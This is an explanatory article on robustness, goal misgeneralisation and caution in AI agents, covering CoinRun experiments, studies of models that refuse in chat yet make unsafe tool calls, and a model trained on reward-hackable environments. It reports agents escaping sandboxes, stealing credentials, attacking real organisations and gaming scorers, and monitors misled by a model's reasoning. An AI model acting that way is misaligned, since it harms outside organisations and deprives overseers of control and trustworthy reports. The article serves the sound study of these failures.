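Domain-wise training was almost ten points better than ERM on the coloured digits but at most half a point better elsewhere. It did no worse than ERM on either correlation shift (the first two columns) or diversity shift (the last two). The penalty method did much worse than ERM on the wildlife photographs. Its proven guarantee covers only shifts within a certain radius of the training distribution, and a new camera site is probably well outside it.

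These experiments measure accuracy in new environments, not under attack. Domain-wise training probably gives little protection against an attacker who can tailor the changes to each image, because the network is never trained on such changes. Ordinary adversarial training has the opposite limitation. Developers could use both, but each extra attack used in training takes computation and might reduce accuracy. The best balance would depend on the threats they expect.

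The idea also works in the other direction, with each type of attack treated as an environment. For attack types $S_1, \dots, S_k$, the developer would minimise the loss under the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{j}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S_j}\ell(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The aim is to protect the system from an attacker who picks whichever type of attack works best. As with group DRO, the developer has to list the types in advance, although some of the protection may carry over to types not on the list.

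### When progress on one goal helps another

A developer who improves one of these properties still has to test the others. The table shows when each kind of improvement has helped or hurt.

| Improvement | Other goal | Helps | Hurts | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to small pixel changes | Accuracy on corrupted images | Noise and blur, when training uses small attacks | Fog and low contrast on CIFAR-10; many ImageNet networks trained on larger attacks | Some ImageNet networks, after allowing for lower ordinary accuracy |
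| Resistance to small pixel changes | Accuracy in new environments | Art, cartoons and, for some networks, sketches | New backgrounds, especially after $\ell_2$ training; unusual viewpoints | Wildlife photographs from new cameras |
| Resistance to small pixel changes | Resistance to attack after a shift | Modest shifts from CIFAR-10 | | |
| Resistance to small pixel changes | Recognising unfamiliar images | | $\ell_\infty$ training | $\ell_2$ training |
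| More examples of ordinary data | Resistance to attack | Attacks that stay within realistic data | | Ordinary pixel attacks on networks without adversarial training |
| Broad pre-training | Resistance to attack | ViT networks | Swin networks; CLIP as a start for adversarial training | A larger image collection as a start for adversarial training of Swin |
| Less reliance on a spurious feature | Resistance to attack | In theory, if the feature is fragile | In theory, if the feature is sturdy and still predicts the answer | In the two-feature example, an $\ell_\infty$ limit with features of equal scale |

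## What if a system stays capable in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal?

An agent can fail in a new environment in two ways that an accuracy score does not distinguish. It may lose its skills, which researchers call *capability misgeneralisation*, or keep them but use them for something its developers did not intend, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that lost its ability to navigate under one change to its environment, but stayed capable and pursued the wrong goal under another. The agent had to discover the correct order in which to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape, receiving a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned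 the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still avoided obstacles as well as before, but it followed the new bot and was penalised repeatedly. It scored well below zero, whereas an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

The agent could observe every penalty, and its developers had rewarded only correct visits. The fault therefore differs from *goal misspecification*, where the training objective fails to capture what the developers want, as when a reward model overrates bad answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a system can have both faults. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting but act as though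 it had a different goal. It need not have desires or represent a goal internally.

Better skills can make this failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of the world and a learned estimate of how good each outcome is. Improving the world model normally reduces blunders, but if the estimate is biased, it also helps the agent plan more competently for the wrong outcome. Suppose a courier robot learned to take parcels to the front desk because the recipient always sat there in training. It will leave confidential files at the front desk of every building it visits if it can use lifts and open security doors, whereas a robot that can't use lifts will fail to deliver in a tall building and somebody will notice.

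### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right. They then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged enemies and crossed gaps, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

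*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with a different scoring method. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. This is weak evidence of partial success, because a crude policy that only moved or jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50%, as the coin often lay on the way. When the trained agent had run past a coin, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall instead of turning back.

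Such an agent could have learned either to go right or to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the end wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it got there. Yet the *critic*, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

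### Why the training data cannot decide

In every training level, the goals "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn exactly the same reward, so training on more levels of the same kind would not separate them. The agent's inductive biases determine which goal it learns. Position is a spurious feature, like those that lead image classifiers to mislabel pictures, but here it misleads the agent about what to aim for.

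A little variety in the training levels changes this. Suppose the developer moves the coin in 2% of them, and an agent that always moves to the right still picks up half of the moved coins. It then misses 1% of all coins, so its average reward falls from 10 to 9.9. The loss is small, but training can reduce it by changing the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that randomising the coin's position in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test.

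Sometimes the training data do not define a correct answer. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training data were consistent with pursuing either colour or shape, so whether the agent made a mistake depends on which one the developer cared about.

Even when training data distinguish between two goals, they may do so too weakly. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earned rewards for collecting apples, while shields earned nothing but protected it from monsters. During 25-step training games, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was usually sensible. In 200-step games, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after it had destroyed the monsters. Training on 100-step games, which included stretches without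 monsters, fixed the problem.

Shah and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a more dangerous pair of systems. One does what its developers want, while the other has a different goal but behaves well during training because it expects the developers to shut it down otherwise. If both behave identically in training, developers cannot use training scores to tell them apart. This shows that the second system is possible, but not how likely training is to produce it. Shah and colleagues also accept that many of their examples were built to show the failure and so are little evidence of how often it happens.

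### Refusals that do not carry over to actions

Benjamin Plaut, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, writes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that he knows of no systematic study of goal misgeneralisation in language models. One obstacle is that outsiders rarely know what was in a model's training data. The closest evidence comes from tests of safety training. Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests mainly in conversation, and researchers have tested whether models still refuse when they can act through tools.

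Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models simulated tools in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and looked for cases where a model refused a request in its final message but had attempted it through tool calls. In one case, the model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while calling the tools that retrieve and export protected records. They found 219 such cases even when the instructions told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool. Blocking forbidden calls did not reduce how often the models attempted them. However, the study used a strict standard in four of the six fields, counting any call to a tool that read sensitive data as forbidden.

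Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared chat and tool use more directly. They wrote each harmful request in a chat version and in versions for a model with tools, then counted how often a model that refused in chat made an unsafe tool call. The table gives percentages, and its third column pools all the system instructions they tried, including some that encouraged tool use.

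| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on refused requests | With neutral instructions | With safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 52 | 63 | 39 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 29 | 25 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 23 | 37 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63 | 13 | 25 | 3 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to go on to make an unsafe tool call. A developer who tested only conversation would have missed this difference. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. One weakness of the comparison is that the tool versions named particular tools, so the wording changed along with the setting.

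*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when these models have tools, they still register much of the harmfulness internally but turn it into refusal differently. Much of this change appears as soon as a tool is available. Gupta and colleagues found that an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, and that weaker signals predicted unsafe calls in all five. But restoring the signal to its chat level prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all.

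This resembles goal misgeneralisation, because a model that can recognise harm seems to have learned something like "refuse in conversation" instead of "do not help with this", but the resemblance is not proof. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models that handle images as well as text also refused less often with tools, and suggests that the harmful request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. Repeating the request just before the final answer partly restored the refusals. If the model had learned the wrong goal, it is not obvious that a reminder would help. In all these tests, a user also had to ask for something harmful. Anthropic (2026) calls helping with such requests harmful compliance and distinguishes it from agentic misalignment, in which a model pursues motivations of its own.

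Safety training on text sometimes carries over to tool use. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), training on written refusals alone made three models less likely to call tools for harmful requests. The rate of such calls fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B, and all three kept at least 94.9% of their legitimate calls. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls, but its legitimate calls fell to 80.7%. With one training run per model, some of the variation may be chance, but a developer still can't assume that the transfer will happen.

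### When training rewards cheating

Unwanted behaviour can also spread beyond its original setting. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating instead of doing the task. The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour in simulated tests went well beyond tricking a grader. For example, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. The same model without this training never made unauthorised attacks.

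The model's behaviour changed in many settings, but not all. It appeared well behaved on tests with no clear grader, so ordinary safety tests would probably have missed the problem. This pattern fits a model that pursues a high score on whatever task it has. The original fault was misspecification, because the training rewarded cheating, but the model then applied what it had learned in far more serious settings than those it was trained in. The training was large-scale, so the result does not show whether a small amount of fine-tuning would have the same effect.

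### Agents that attacked real systems

In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests. Anthropic investigated four incidents involving its Claude models. Each began as an exercise in which a model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real.

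Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took this at face value but later changed its mind. Separate copies of the model that saw individual pieces of evidence out of context were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and been reckless in pursuit of its task.

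These findings partly support misgeneralisation. The models kept their hacking skills and used them where nobody intended, and Mythos 5 could apparently read the evidence it dismissed. Anthropic had never tested an exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality. It also found that adding alignment training environments reduced biased reasoning, as one would expect if the earlier training had been too narrow.

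But Anthropic had already seen milder forms of both faults, and it found biased reasoning in training transcripts. Under Plaut's definition, a fault that already appears in training is not misgeneralisation. Anthropic identified no single root cause and found no goals beyond the assigned task. Qi and colleagues tentatively call rewarded cheating a plausible risk factor for the incidents, but their experiment shows only that it can produce such behaviour.

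OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This fits an explanation based on rewards, but it doesn't show whether training had directly encouraged such behaviour or the agents had generalised from milder behaviour.

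### Asking for help

Plaut starts from the premise that distribution shift is unavoidable for agents in the real world, because nobody can train for every situation and the world keeps changing. Training also can't ensure that an agent always generalises correctly. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty worktop may later find a vase there, and its training doesn't determine whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Human supervisors are too few and too slow to check every action of every agent, and an AI supervisor could misgeneralise too.

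He therefore proposes that agents should recognise when they are uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, and then ask for help or hold back. Holding back, or *abstention*, means doing nothing or following a fallback plan known to be safe. The robot would only have to notice that its training did not cover how to treat the vase, without working out the vase's value.

Asking a person to choose between possible goals can help an agent pursue the right one. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 of the altered CoinRun levels without any rewards. Their algorithm then formed two hypotheses about the goal and showed a person an image representing each. The person chose the coin, and after training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. A version that pursued both goals without asking got it in 65.42%. The agent that asked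 still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Independent tests would also be valuable, because Armstrong's company owns the algorithm.

Mathematical results show why help can be necessary. Suppose an agent faces two unfamiliar buttons, one leading to a high reward for ever and the other to none. It can't find out which is which by pressing one without risking all future reward. Plaut and his colleagues prove that an agent with a mentor to ask can perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. If its questions grew with the square root of the number of steps, for instance, it would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps but only 1,000 times in a million. The proof assumes that what is right in one situation is a good guide to similar ones, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic.

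### When is it worth asking?

If a mistake costs $L$, asking costs $c$, and the agent's chance of making a mistake is $p$, it should ask when

$$p\,L > c$$

With a mistake costing 100 and a question costing 2, the agent should ask whenever its chance of error exceeds 2%.

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of $p$. Suppose the agent estimates 1%, perhaps because that was its error rate on ordinary test data, but the true value in the new environment is 20%. It expects to lose 1 by acting, so it acts without asking and loses 20 on average. Over 1,000 such decisions it makes about 200 mistakes and loses about 20,000, when asking every time would have lost it 2,000. Overestimating $p$ does much less harm. An agent that estimates 20% when the true value is 1% loses 2 by asking, instead of an expected 1 by acting.

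Average error rates can hide the problem. Suppose an error carries a loss of 100, and asking for guidance prevents the error but carries a loss of 2. If 95% of an agent's decisions are familiar, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 5% are unfamiliar, with an error rate of 20%, its overall error rate is just under 1.5%. An agent that used only this figure would never ask, and its average loss would be 1.48 per decision. An agent that identified the unfamiliar cases perfectly would ask only about those and reduce the loss to 0.58. A detector that caught half of them and raised false alarms on 10% of the familiar cases would reduce it to 1.17, about a third of the possible reduction.

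The rule also assumes that the person who answers is right. If people gave bad advice on 5% of these questions, the expected loss from asking would be $2 + 0.05 \times 100 = 7$, and the agent should ask only when its own chance of error is above 7%.

### How well do systems recognise unfamiliar situations?

Developers can check for low confidence, train several models and look for disagreement, or train a detector to flag inputs that fall outside a learned boundary around the training inputs. Shah and colleagues suggest catching goal misgeneralisation by keeping many models that fit the training data and deferring to people when the models disagree. They warn that requiring unanimity could make a system too cautious to be useful.

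Detection worked poorly on CoinRun. Plaut and his colleagues ran experiments in which an agent could hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level. Sophisticated detectors, including ones based on disagreement and on boundaries, did no better than asking the mentor at random. Two simple rules did best, though only moderately well. One was to ask when the agent's most likely action had a low probability, and the other was to ask with a fixed probability at every step. The fixed-probability rule works because an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level longer and so gets more chances to ask. It would be much less useful if reaching the wrong goal did immediate damage.

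Plaut suggests that moving a small yellow object is a subtler change than those in the usual tests. The agent's confidence may also concern its next action rather than its goal. An agent that has learned to go right can be nearly certain which button to press next, but that certainty is no evidence that its developers wanted it to go right.

Language models offer somewhat better signals. Plaut and his colleagues tested 15 of them on multiple-choice questions and measured the probability each assigned to its chosen answer. The chat models' probabilities were unreliable as percentages, but answers with higher probabilities were still more likely to be correct, and this relationship was stronger in more capable models. The probabilities can therefore rank answers by risk, but they don't show where the 2% line falls. A developer could find the line from labelled examples, but it may be wrong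 in a new environment.

Giving agents permission to stop can also help. Plaut's group told 12 language models to quit a task if, among other things, they could not rule out harmful consequences. Over 144 simulated tasks with tools, average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. A shorter instruction that only mentioned the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. Another language model assigned the scores. The experiment also did not test a safety reminder that made no mention of quitting, so part of the gain may have come from the reminder.

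Detectors can also be fooled. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. Nobody had set out to deceive the monitors, but an attacker could look for inputs that mislead the system and appear familiar to its detector, much as attackers bypassed the altered-image detectors described earlier. An attacker could also trigger false alarms until the people answering them stopped paying attention. A system that had learned the wrong goal might also have reason not to ask for help. Plaut accepts this, and intends his approach for training agents that are uncertain about their objective, not for guarding against agents that already conceal one.

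### How far can caution replace generalisation?

Caution lets a developer deploy a system that can't identify the right action in every situation. This works if the system can roughly detect those situations, waiting is safe, and someone is available to answer its questions. An assistant that drafts payments can usually wait for approval. A car on a motorway can't stop to ask for help, and even pulling over as a fallback takes skill in unfamiliar traffic.

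The time people have to answer questions is another limit. If 1,000 agents each make 100 decisions a day and ask a person about 2% of them, people have to answer 2,000 questions a day. At five minutes each, that takes about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. In an environment where the agents asked a person about 20% of their decisions, it would take more than 200 people.

A generalist system also cannot ask about everything new, because almost every situation it meets is new in some respect. The coffee robot has to ignore an unfamiliar pattern on a mug but stop for an unfamiliar vase. To tell which differences matter, it must already generalise well about what people value. Caution can make up for gaps in what a system knows how to do, but it still depends on the system's ability to judge new situations.
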